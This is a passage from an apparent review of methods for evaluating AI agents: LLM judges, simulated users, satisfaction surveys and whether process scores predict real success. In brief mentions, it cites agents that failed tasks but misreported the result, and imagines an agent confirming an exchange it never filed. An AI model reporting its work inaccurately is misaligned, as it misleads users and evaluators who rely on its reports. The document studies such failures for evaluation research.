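Models also differed in the kind of mistake they made. Of the 48 runs that at least four of the five adapted methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini, 30 were successes that the judges rejected. In one, the agent created the requested folder and then left that screen, so the final screenshot didn't show the folder. Of the 78 runs that at least four methods got wrong with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 were failures that the judges passed. The judges often overlooked a condition in these runs, such as "nearest" in a request for the nearest parking lot.

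MobileJudgeBench tests judges only on success, although the raters' form also asked about side effects, repetition and efficiency. OSWorld-Pro tests a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some more detailed questions. The model's lowest score was for judging whether a subgoal was feasible, at 61.9 against 91.6 for people. Human raters marked 15.3% of cases infeasible, while the model marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. A judge that misses infeasible subgoals will count them as failures by the agent.

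### How judging errors compound

Suppose a judge labels each step correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of labeling every step in a 20-step run correctly. A rule that fails any run with a step the judge labels bad would therefore reject about 64% of flawless runs.

Averaging the step scores distorts the result much less. If a good step scores 1 and a bad step 0, a flawless 20-step run would score 0.95 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. But averaging reduces only random errors. If the judge scores every step 0.1 too high, the average will also be 0.1 too high.

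Errors within a run are unlikely to be independent, since one mistake about the task may lead a judge to mislabel many steps. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of runs, the judge would label every step correctly in the other 95%. An evaluator therefore can't calculate accuracy per run from accuracy per step alone and has to measure both.

Evidence on grading steps separately is mixed. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82.0 out of 100 on step-level questions but correctly predicted the final status of 94.1% of subgoals. A subgoal counts as completed if any step completes it, so some errors about individual steps don't affect the result. In *iOSWorld*, a judge that graded steps separately agreed less with people than one that read the whole run. The step-by-step judge's kappa was only 0.51–0.61, mainly because it was too lenient.

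#### Chaining several imperfect stages

Caban applies similar arithmetic to the whole evaluation. The model has three parts: V₁ for how well the tasks represent the intended skill, V₂ for how closely simulated users match real ones, and V₃ for how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. It sets a limit on the validity of the final score:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42, although no single part is below 0.70.

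Caban assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, and presents the formula as a conceptual bound without a proof. A pass-or-fail example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the simulated user causes the wrong result in 10% of runs, and the judge misreads 10% of results. Multiplying the two accuracies gives 81%. If the errors are independent, the final verdict is right in 82% of runs, because the two errors cancel out in 1% of them. If the errors never coincide, the verdict is right in 80% of runs. If they always coincide, they always cancel out and every verdict is right. The product is a reasonable estimate here, but it isn't an upper limit.

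The inputs are also hard to obtain. Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks, but that figure comes from the benchmark's airline tasks, 38% of which were passed by an agent that did nothing. V₂ is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. V₃ has no value because τ-bench grades with a script, so there are no second rater's judgments to compare. Caban therefore doesn't calculate a total for any published benchmark. Having experts judge a sample of complete runs with real users, then comparing that success rate with the benchmark's, would be a more direct check. It would measure the combined error of the simulated user and the grader without assuming that the two errors are independent.

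#### Why a panel may not fix the problem

Several judges can outvote one judge's mistake only if most of them don't make it too. In MobileJudgeBench, when the five adapted methods used GPT-5-mini, at least four of them were wrong on 48 of the 931 runs. Given the methods' accuracy, we would expect about 3 such runs if their errors were independent. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78 such runs, compared with an expected 4 or so.

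Some runs seem to mislead judges whichever of the two models they use, since 22 runs appear in both groups, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Sharing a model may therefore not be the only reason judges make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that these runs are ambiguous.

Voting is still useful for setting the grader's strictness. With GPT-5-mini, passing a run when at least three of the six methods approved gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%.

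### Agreement and accuracy

If a grader agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, an evaluator can reasonably use it in their place on similar runs. If the experts disagree, the grader has no clear standard to match. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and their intraclass correlation was only 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A better grader wouldn't help in that case until someone defined the question more clearly.

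High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. This is a particular risk when the raters helped design the score, as they did for AgentBoard's progress rate. A script can also be consistent but wrong. In Caban's example, a check that searches for "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as an answer to a question about the capital of France.

Agreement with experts also doesn't show whether the process faults they penalize lead to worse results. Suppose five engineers all mark down coding runs that skip testing, and a judge reproduces their marks exactly. Agreement would be perfect even if the untested fixes broke no more often after release than the tested ones. Checking whether they did would require tracking the fixes after release.

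## Comparing scores with what users say and do

The person who made a request knows things that an expert can't learn from the log. In the jacket run, an expert can see that the exchange is on record and that the agent looked up the order twice. The customer knows whether they needed the jacket by Saturday, whether the conversation felt slow, and whether they would use the service again. But the customer can't see the shop's database, so their opinion of the result depends on what the agent told them. If the agent had confirmed an exchange it never filed, the customer would have left just as satisfied.

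Evaluators should therefore ask the user for a rating twice, once when the agent delivers the result and again after the user has checked it. For the jacket, the second rating could wait until the parcel arrives.

User surveys need carefully designed questions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked about success separately from efficiency, effort and willingness to use the agent again. Their survey also had a separate answer for tasks that failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, without which a correct refusal would look like a failure.

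*PersonaCUABench* collects ratings at both points, although a language model plays the users. On tasks that change a website, the simulated user first sees the agent's reply and later sees what changed on the site. In 800 failed runs of these tasks, simulated users believed the task was done 56% of the time at delivery and 27% after checking. The table covers 343 of these runs, all on tasks where the same agent had succeeded with the original instruction.

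| What happened | Runs | Believed done at delivery | Believed done after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped early, as the user had asked | 138 | 62% | 7% |
| The agent failed and misreported the result | 75 | 55% | 33% |
| The agent failed and reported it accurately | 130 | 41% | 24% |

The first row shows how a second rating can go wrong. These simulated users had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and they got it. Their second rating fell because their instructions still contained the original task, which included the final submission. A follow-up survey should show users their own request and ask whether the agent did what they asked.

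### The same task in the user's own words

*PersonaCUABench* tests whether agents serve different people equally well. Its 44 personas include experts, older adults, young adults and busy professionals. Each persona rewords a task and answers the agent's questions. Nine models attempted 74 tasks, each in its original wording and in four personas' versions.

On average, the share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the personas' wording. The share was highest for experts (0.504) and lowest for older adults (0.402). In 59.9% of the persona runs that lost points, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got something wrong. Another 17.1% lost points only on requirements that the user never mentioned.

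Another 11.2% were stops the user had requested, which the checker counted as failures. These are the 138 runs in the table, which each scored zero. Counting them all as full successes would raise the average over the 2,664 persona runs from 0.441 to about 0.49, so most of the drop would remain.

Some users were also dissatisfied with completed tasks. The simulated user gave the top rating to 62.7% of fully completed runs with persona requests and 84.1% of those with original requests. Part of this gap may arise because the model rated persona runs in character, with a budget and a level of patience to consider, but rated the original requests without any profile.

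GPT-5.6 Terra played every user and gave all of these satisfaction ratings. Two human annotators rated a sample of the same runs and matched its rating at delivery only about 37% of the time, although they were within one point in nearly 80% of cases. Weighted kappa was 0.37 for one annotator and 0.44 for the other. The annotators hadn't made the requests themselves, so the disagreement doesn't show which ratings were right. The 62.7% suggests that completion and satisfaction can differ, but it doesn't estimate how many real customers would be satisfied.

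### What a satisfied user tells an evaluator

People's ratings can also be a poor guide to whether an agent succeeded. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 customer service conversations on a seven-point scale. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that the raters found satisfactory, and in 57.3% of all 150, so a good rating didn't make success any more likely. The ratings predicted success with an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing (0.5).

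The raters agreed with one another fairly well (alpha was 0.79), so careless rating doesn't explain the result. But they were reading conversations between agents and simulated customers, not rating help with their own refunds or flights, so the study is better evidence about satisfaction judged from a transcript than about the satisfaction of real customers.

Ratings depend a good deal on what the rater can see. Bodhwani and colleagues also used language models as judges on a larger set of conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. When the judge saw only the conversation, 32.7% of the conversations that satisfied it had failed. That share was 20.0% when the judge also saw the goal and the tool calls and was instructed to consider whether the agent resolved the task.

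A user's belief that the task is done has a similar weakness. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, simulated callers declared their goal met on 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls failed verification. About 31% of the 3,230 calls in the main results passed. If those results include all 2,072 calls, only about 5% of calls passed when the caller did not declare the goal met, compared with 46% when the caller did. The lack of a declaration would then be much stronger evidence of failure than a declaration is of success.

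Satisfaction looks more useful when evaluators average it over many conversations. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared users' satisfaction ratings of voice and audio models with the share of task steps each model completed. It found a correlation of 0.87, which is strong, though the paper calls it moderate. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual users, and models that differ widely in ability are easy to tell apart. When two models complete similar shares of steps, the one that completes fewer can still get the higher rating. Users rated one system that completed 64.1% of steps 4.27 out of 6, and another that completed 61.2% 4.43.

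Companies that don't survey users sometimes treat the absence of complaints as a sign of success. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines an invisible failure as one that the user doesn't notice or react to, and notes that the user may even thank the AI. Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* reports that nearly one in seven interactions that looked successful in the company's logs had failed the user. Salesforce based this figure on a review of transcripts, not on users' reports, and gives no sample size or method. The figure is a reason to check sessions that look successful, but a poor estimate of how many fail elsewhere.

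### People and simulated users on the same tasks

Asking real people is slow and expensive, so most tests of conversational agents use simulated users. To test this substitution, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the database check stayed the same.

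The simulated customers were easier to deal with. The table compares people with GPT-4o as the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode with no other words, wasn't sure which order the purifier was in, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained everything in full sentences and finished in three.

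To compare such rates, the researchers calculate

similarity = 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates) × 100

For politeness, the score is 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100, or about 48 out of 100. The overall index averages four behaviour scores like this one with two other scores, one for how closely the agent's success rates match and one for how closely the ratings match. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

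The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models acting as users than with people. Its success rate was lower with four models trained to imitate people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

Asking GPT-5 mini to act more like a person didn't fix the problem in a small test on 50 tasks. The model became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

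Simulated users also rated the agent more favorably than people did overall. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were 1.11 points higher than people's, on a scale with only three options. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were 0.15 points lower.

#### What the database check missed

The people playing the customer often disagreed with the automatic check about whether a run had succeeded. They considered 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore about as likely to report success whether a run passed or failed. Ratings of efficiency and overall quality were also nearly the same for both groups of runs.

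Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check is largely unrelated to quality as people perceive it. The data support this, but they don't show that the check is usually wrong, because the disagreements have several possible causes:

- **Correct refusals.** The check passed 81% of the runs in which people reported that a policy had prevented the task. If the 33% includes these runs, some of the disagreement is only about what to call a refusal.
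- **Improvised choices.** The check expects one final database. A person who accepts a different item from the one in the instructions can be content with a run that fails.
- **Mistaken customers.** The participants saw some of the agent's tool activity, more than a real customer would, but they could still miss an error in the record.
- **Nothing at stake.** Someone playing a role may forgive a wrong refund more easily than someone whose money is missing.

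Evaluators can separate these causes by having an expert examine the final database, the conversation and the customer's comments for a sample of the disagreements.

### Who the simulation represents worst

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, according to how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. They then calculated

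calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

where h is the success rate with people at each level, s is the rate with simulated users, and w is the share of the human runs at that level.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, close to its 50% average with simulated users across the six levels. But the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points; the overall rates were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people.

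The error on the hardest tasks is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers put a task in that group because all five of its runs had failed. Some of those failures were presumably bad luck, so another five runs with the same simulated user might have produced a few successes. This selection doesn't readily explain the gap on the moderate tasks.

The simulation also fitted some groups better than others. The table shows participants aged 18–34.

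| Group | Calibration error | Success rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate didn't differ significantly between countries, but it did between speakers of two US dialects, and that gap grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second group had only 22 people. A benchmark with one simulated user would give the same success rate for both groups.

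### Simulated users who break their instructions

A simulated user can also fail to follow the test's instructions, which is a simpler job than acting like a person. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks while GPT-5.5 remained the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. Two success rates are therefore hard to compare unless the same model played the user in both tests.

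Rankings may be more reliable. When Bodhwani and colleagues changed the simulated user in a test of 25 model configurations, the correlation between a judge's ranking and the ranking by task success fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. But those configurations varied widely in ability. Among pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the less successful one higher 31% of the time.

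In 24.4% of the successful runs in *UserProxyBench*, the simulated user broke its instructions. The most common fault, giving information before the agent asked for it, lowered the agent's success rate by about 4 points on average. Straying from the assigned goal was much rarer but lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

Volunteered information is a bigger problem for process scores than for outcome checks. In successful runs where the user volunteered too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. If the jacket customer opens with an order number and the size they want, the agent has less to find out and will look more efficient. Evaluators who compare process scores should check that the simulated users revealed information at the same pace.

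A language model judged whether the simulated users had followed their instructions, but it missed some faults. On telecom tasks, a script found 54 runs in which the user skipped a required action, such as changing a phone setting, and the judge found nothing wrong with the user in 23 of them. Jain and Sandhu also make clear that they measure whether simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they behave like real customers.

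### Replaying recorded sessions

An evaluator can use recorded sessions to base simulated users on real ones, but can't simply resend the old messages to a new agent. For example, a developer's complaint about an early commit makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

*SWE-WhatIf* lists what the developer wanted and what led them to raise or drop each request. After each turn by the new agent, a language model checks which of these conditions now hold, updates the list, and writes the next message in the developer's style. For example, the simulated developer objects to an early commit only if the new agent makes one.

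The score takes account of how much help the agent needed:

adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Both message counts leave out the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 80% of the goals and the real developer sent five further messages. If the simulated developer sends seven, the score is 0.8 × (5 + 1)/(7 + 1), or 0.6. If the simulated developer sends only three, the score is 1.2, so it isn't a percentage of work done. The score also treats a short approval and a long correction as equal effort.

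The researchers compared several simulated users on 89 sessions and looked for four kinds of departure from the real developer. A language model labelled the messages, and the table shows the share of replays with at least one message of each kind.

| Simulated user | Asks too early | Asks for extra work | Lets the agent continue where the real user stepped in | Leaves out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
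| Given a list of goals | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| Follows a script of the real messages | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

When the new agent took a different route, the scripted user often had no suitable message and told the agent to continue. *SWE-WhatIf* mostly avoids this, but more than half of its replays include a request for work that the real developer never wanted, such as running the checks again. These requests can make an agent look slower than it is.

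Sixteen developers read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them, and 13% as unlike them. Each replay lasted at most three turns, so the study doesn't show how well the imitation works in longer sessions.

*SWE-WhatIf* also ranked five coding models. Its ranking agreed more closely with one based on real users' sessions (0.80) than a scripted simulator's ranking did (0.60), but with only five models, that difference reflects the order of a single pair. The ranking also varied with the kind of requests the developer made. GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks where no requests depended on what had happened earlier in the session, and fourth on tasks where some did.

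Replays keep some of the oversights in the original recording. *SWE-WhatIf* assumes that developers accepted anything they didn't object to, so the simulated developer may treat a mistake that the real one missed as intended. The simulated developer also reads every tool result, which few people do.

### When an agent takes the user's place

Developers also use agents as stand-ins for people to test whether software is easy to use. *Beyond Task Completion: Measuring Interaction Cost in Terminal User Interfaces* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the success and effort of six experienced terminal users and an agent on 84 tasks in 15 text-based programs. Both saw the same programs and could use only a keyboard. The study measured two kinds of effort. Interpretation is the work of figuring out what to do, measured by the time people took and the amount of reasoning text the agent produced.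 Operation is the number of keys pressed.

| Measure | People, average | Agent, average | Rank correlation across tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 76.4% | 82.9% | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| Interpretation | 57 seconds | 18,300 tokens | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| Operation | 43 keys | 34 keys | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.88 |

People and the agent had similar overall success rates but often failed on different tasks. The interval for the correlation between their failures includes zero, so the agent's failures are a poor guide to where people will fail. The agent's effort is a better guide to which tasks will take people more work.

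Some of the agreement on keys arises because a task that requires a long file name takes more typing for anyone. The correlation was 0.89 for keys that type characters and 0.48 for all other keys, such as arrows and Enter. The interval for the second correlation still excludes zero.

The time people took is a rough measure of interpretation, since it includes the time they spent typing. The contrast between success and effort is also less certain than it looks from the point estimates. Each task had only six human attempts and three agent runs, so the success rates are coarse, which probably weakens their correlation. The intervals for success and interpretation overlap considerably, so a larger study might find a smaller difference.

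## Testing whether a process score predicts real success

A judge and a panel of experts may agree that an agent handled the jacket exchange carelessly, yet the customer may get the right jacket and never contact the shop again. Whether careless runs turn out worse is a separate question, and people make three different claims about it:

- **The score correlates with the outcome check.** Runs with high scores pass more often.
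- **The score predicts a later consequence.** Customers whose exchanges scored well contact the shop about the same order less often.
- **The score adds to what the evaluator already has.** Even among exchanges with the same verdict and a similar cost, those with higher scores lead to fewer contacts.

The second property is called predictive validity and the third incremental validity. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine coding benchmarks and calls for more evidence on what benchmark scores predict.

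ClawTrack's correlation of 0.466 supports only the first claim. About 78% of the variation in process scores is not shared with task success, and that remainder could be useful information about quality or just the judge's mistakes. A higher correlation wouldn't show that the process score adds useful information, because a perfect correlation would make the score redundant. The AUC in AgentLens has the same limitation.

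A score can also predict a later consequence and still add nothing. Imagine 100 jacket exchanges.

| Outcome check | Process score | Runs | No later problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | High | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Pass | Low | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Fail | High | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Fail | Low | 30 | 6 (20%) |

Overall, 70% of high-scoring runs led to no later problem, compared with 35% of low-scoring runs. But once the shop knows whether a run passed, the score doesn't help it predict later problems.

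### A study with a hidden result

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, test the third claim directly. They calculate

added value = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)

where E is the later consequence, T the visible result, C the cost and S the process score. The function m, here AUC, measures how well the information after the bar predicts E.

In each of the study's 158 tasks, an agent received a real project with an unfixed bug and had to write a software test that would fail because of the bug. Three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, produced 1,255 runs of up to 14 actions each.

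The visible result came from running the submitted test on the buggy code. A good test should fail there, but so will many badly written ones. The hidden endpoint separated the two using the real fix, which the agent never saw. The test had to stop failing after the fix, give the same result when repeated, and keep failing after an unrelated change to the code.

| Visible result | Runs | Met the hidden endpoint |
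|---|---|---|
| No test submitted | 115 | 0 |
| Test did not run | 232 | 0 |
| Test ran and passed | 186 | 0 |
| Test ran and failed | 722 | 208 (28.8%) |

A judge read each run, including the finished test, and scored it from 1 to 5 on grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery. The process score was the mean of the five. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict the endpoint, first from the visible result, tokens, time and number of turns, and then with the process score added. For the main results, they tested the predictions on a repository they had not used to fit the model.

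| Judge | AUC of the score alone | AUC added to visible result and cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 0.700 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

Only the largest judge, the 32B model, added a detectable gain. The smaller ones may have added a little, since the study could reliably detect only gains of about 0.024 or more. On the same runs, the 32B judge's gain was 0.027 to 0.036 larger than each of the other four judges' gains, and the intervals for all four differences exclude zero. Google's Gemma 3 judges followed a similar pattern. The 27B model added 0.049, while the 4B and 12B models added 0.003 or less.

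Visible result and cost, which are free to collect, together predicted real success better than any judge alone, with an AUC of 0.826 against 0.728 for the best judge. Adding that judge raised the AUC to 0.876.

The gain also varied widely between agents. The 32B judge added 0.110 on runs by the smallest agent but 0.020 and 0.012 on runs by the other two, and the intervals for both smaller gains include zero. The visible result and cost were much less informative about the smallest agent, which left more for the judge to add. An evaluator with a stronger agent shouldn't expect a gain of 0.050.

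#### Can simple counters replace the judge?

Yan and colleagues also tried eight counters that need no judge, such as the number of searches, the number of files read and whether the agent ever ran its own test. Adding these to the baseline reduced the 32B judge's gain to 0.020 (interval −0.001 to 0.048). The paper concludes that the counters recover most of what the judge adds, but its figures appear to support a different conclusion.

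| Information in the baseline | AUC without the judge | AUC with the judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 | 0.820 | 0.152 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 | 0.050 |
| Visible result, cost and counters | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.020 |

The counters raised the baseline of 0.826 by only 0.001. If they contained the judge's information, they should have raised it towards 0.876. The judge's gain shrank because the predictions that used the judge fell from 0.876 to 0.847 when the counters were added. One possible reason is overfitting, where a model with more inputs learns patterns from some repositories that don't hold in others. The counters are easy to log, but this result is a poor reason to drop the judge.

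#### Steps or finished work?

The judge's scores may reflect the finished test rather than the steps that led to it. Specificity was the most useful dimension, with an AUC of 0.753 alone and a gain of 0.060, but it closely resembles what the endpoint requires of a test. Recovery, the only dimension not tied to the endpoint's definition, had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing.

Three published metrics showed a similar split on the same runs.

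| Metric | AUC alone | AUC added to visible result and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric from MCP-Bench, a tool-use benchmark | 0.749 | 0.053 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, which grades the whole reasoning process | 0.718 | 0.034 |
| TRACE | 0.575 | −0.006 |

Yan and colleagues explain that the first two rubrics take into account what the test does, while TRACE scores the process. TRACE may do better on the question-answering tasks it was designed for.

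Showing a judge the finished test without the trajectory would separate the two explanations, but none of the study's four evidence conditions does this. A score based on only the first four actions added 0.061 to a baseline for the same part of the run. This suggests that the early steps matter, but an agent could already have drafted its test by then.

#### Where the score helped

The benefit was clearest among the 722 tests that ran and failed, which all look the same to a developer. Of those with a process score above the median, 42.0% met the hidden endpoint, compared with 17.2% of the others. A developer with limited time should start with the higher-scoring group. But more than half of the tests in that group were not useful, and discarding the other group would have lost about a third of the useful tests.

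Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this difference. In 46 pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task, the two runs had the same visible result but opposite results on the endpoint. The successful run had the higher score in 26 pairs and the lower score in 9, and the other 11 were ties.

The score seems better suited to deciding which runs a person should check than to making other decisions. Using it to choose among several attempts at a task improved the result by only 0.006, and using it to decide whether to retry gained almost nothing.

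These results all come from one kind of work, with small open models as both agents and judges. Two repositories supplied 91% of the useful tests, while another, with 295 runs, supplied only one. A stronger judge might add more, but a stronger agent might leave less for the judge to add. The study included no frontier models, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

A second study of incremental validity found no improvement. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, predicted success in 1,547 customer service runs by six models, leaving out one model at a time. Benchmark scores and task features gave an AUC of 0.734. Adding estimates of each model's abilities, taken from its runs on other tasks, lowered the AUC to 0.715. This tests whether past runs help predict new ones, not whether a particular run went well. With only six models, it is also weak evidence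 either way.

### What happens when the judge knows the result

Yan and colleagues repeated the scoring but varied the information given to the 32B judge. Giving it the visible result raised the AUC of its score alone by 0.103, from 0.728 to 0.831. Giving it the real fix raised the AUC by only 0.016, and hiding all the tool outputs lowered it by 0.010. Neither of the last two changes was clearly different from zero.

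The judge could get much of the 0.103 without any insight into the process. In 533 of the 1,255 runs, the visible result already ruled out success, so the judge could mark those runs down using information the evaluator already had. When the baseline included the visible result, the informed judge added 0.056, about the same as the uninformed judge's 0.050.

A judge that is given the result can therefore seem much better at judging runs than it is. Hiding the result is hard because it often appears in the log. Agents in this study could run their tests before submitting them, so even the judge that wasn't given the result could often see a test fail. Similarly, ClawTrack's judge reads the final answer. Evaluators should report exactly what the judge saw and compare its score with a baseline that includes the outcome.

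### Measures that only track length

Failing runs are often long because the agent gets stuck and continues until its budget runs out. Any measure that falls as a run gets longer will therefore seem to detect failure, even if it predicts failure no better than the number of steps does.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) screen process measures for coding runs in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*. They pair a passing run with a failing run on the same task, so that easy tasks can't make a measure look good. They keep a measure only if it scores the passing run higher in more than half of the pairs (a concordance above 0.5) and its rank correlation with run length is between -0.25 and 0.25.

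| Measure | Concordance | Correlation with length | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven measures, such as whether actions match stated intentions | 0.541–0.640 | 0.034–0.218 | Kept |
| Agent explores first and edits later | 0.527 | 0.014 | Rejected, because 99.9% of the top runs had the same pattern |
| Agent returns to earlier files | 0.479 | Below 0.25 | Rejected for low concordance |
| Changes of direction lead to progress | 0.202 | Below 0.25 | Rejected for low concordance |
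| Wording carries over between intentions, actions and results | Not given | 0.729 | Rejected for tracking length |

In the fourth row, failing runs scored higher than successful ones about 80% of the time, if few of the pairs were ties. The measure would then predict the outcome well, but in the opposite direction from the one intended. A simple paired test can show that a plausible idea about good work is badly wrong.

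The limit on length could reject a measure that rewards careful testing, because careful testing also makes a run longer. Including length in the baseline, as Yan and colleagues do with turns and tokens, removes the measure's overlap with length without discarding the measure.

Li and colleagues combine the seven measures into a single score with a concordance of 0.732. When they sort 413,278 records into ten equal groups by this score, the share of passing runs rises from 54.1% in the lowest group to 86.9% in the highest. The analysis appears to count every passing run twice, because 413,278 is the sum of their 258,134 distinct runs and the 155,144 that passed. Counting each run once would lower the two figures to roughly 37% and 77%. The pass rate would still rise with the score, but this isn't independent evidence that the score predicts success, because the researchers chose the measures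 for their ability to separate passes from failures.

Their comparisons among passing runs are more informative, because the outcome check can't distinguish between these runs. For 300 tasks, they selected passing runs with high, middle and low scores and asked software engineering students to compare them without seeing the scores. The students agreed with the score in 78.7% of the 724 pairs where their choice didn't depend on the order of presentation.

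They also trained the same model on different sets of 1,024 passing runs and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest process scores | 21.8% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Highest scores, with lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Highest marks from a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

Run length doesn't explain the gain, since training on the shortest runs gave no improvement and the set with matched lengths kept most of the gain. But the researchers trained each version only once. The gap between the highest-scoring and random sets is only 2.8 points, or 14 tasks, which could be due to chance, given how much results varied when Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same set-up. The 5.8-point gap between the highest and lowest sets is more convincing. The result suggests process scores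 can help select training data, but it doesn't show that high-scoring runs give users better software.

### A signal from the model's own training

Some process scores need neither a rubric nor a judge. Developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn a reward more likely. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the trained model with an earlier version to see which actions the training encouraged. For each token, a short piece of text, they calculate

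progress advantage = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the earlier model)

where β is a positive constant. Suppose β is 1. If the trained model gives a token in the exchange request a probability of 0.6 and the earlier model gave it 0.2, the score is log 3, or 1.10. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the score is −1.39. An evaluator then combines the token scores into a score for each step and for the run.

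Dividing by the earlier probability matters because some correct text is rare. Both models assign a tool call a lower probability than ordinary prose, so a low probability alone is weak evidence about whether the call was a good action. Oh and colleagues prove that, if the trained model is optimal for its training objective, the formula gives the action's exact advantage, which is how much its expected reward exceeds the average at that point. The proof covers settings where users and tools respond unpredictably. Real models are only approximately optimal, and the reward in training may differ from what a particular user wants.

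The researchers used the score to predict success on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with 50 airline runs and 114 retail runs per agent. The table compares the score's AUC with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 used as a judge.

| Agent | Airline, progress advantage | Airline, judge | Retail, progress advantage | Retail, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
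| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

Progress advantage did better than the judge on most of the airline runs, but the judge did much better on most of the retail runs. The airline AUCs are uncertain because there were so few runs. The researchers also chose the best way to combine token scores for each application, which may overstate how well their method works, although they report that a single fixed choice still beat the baselines.

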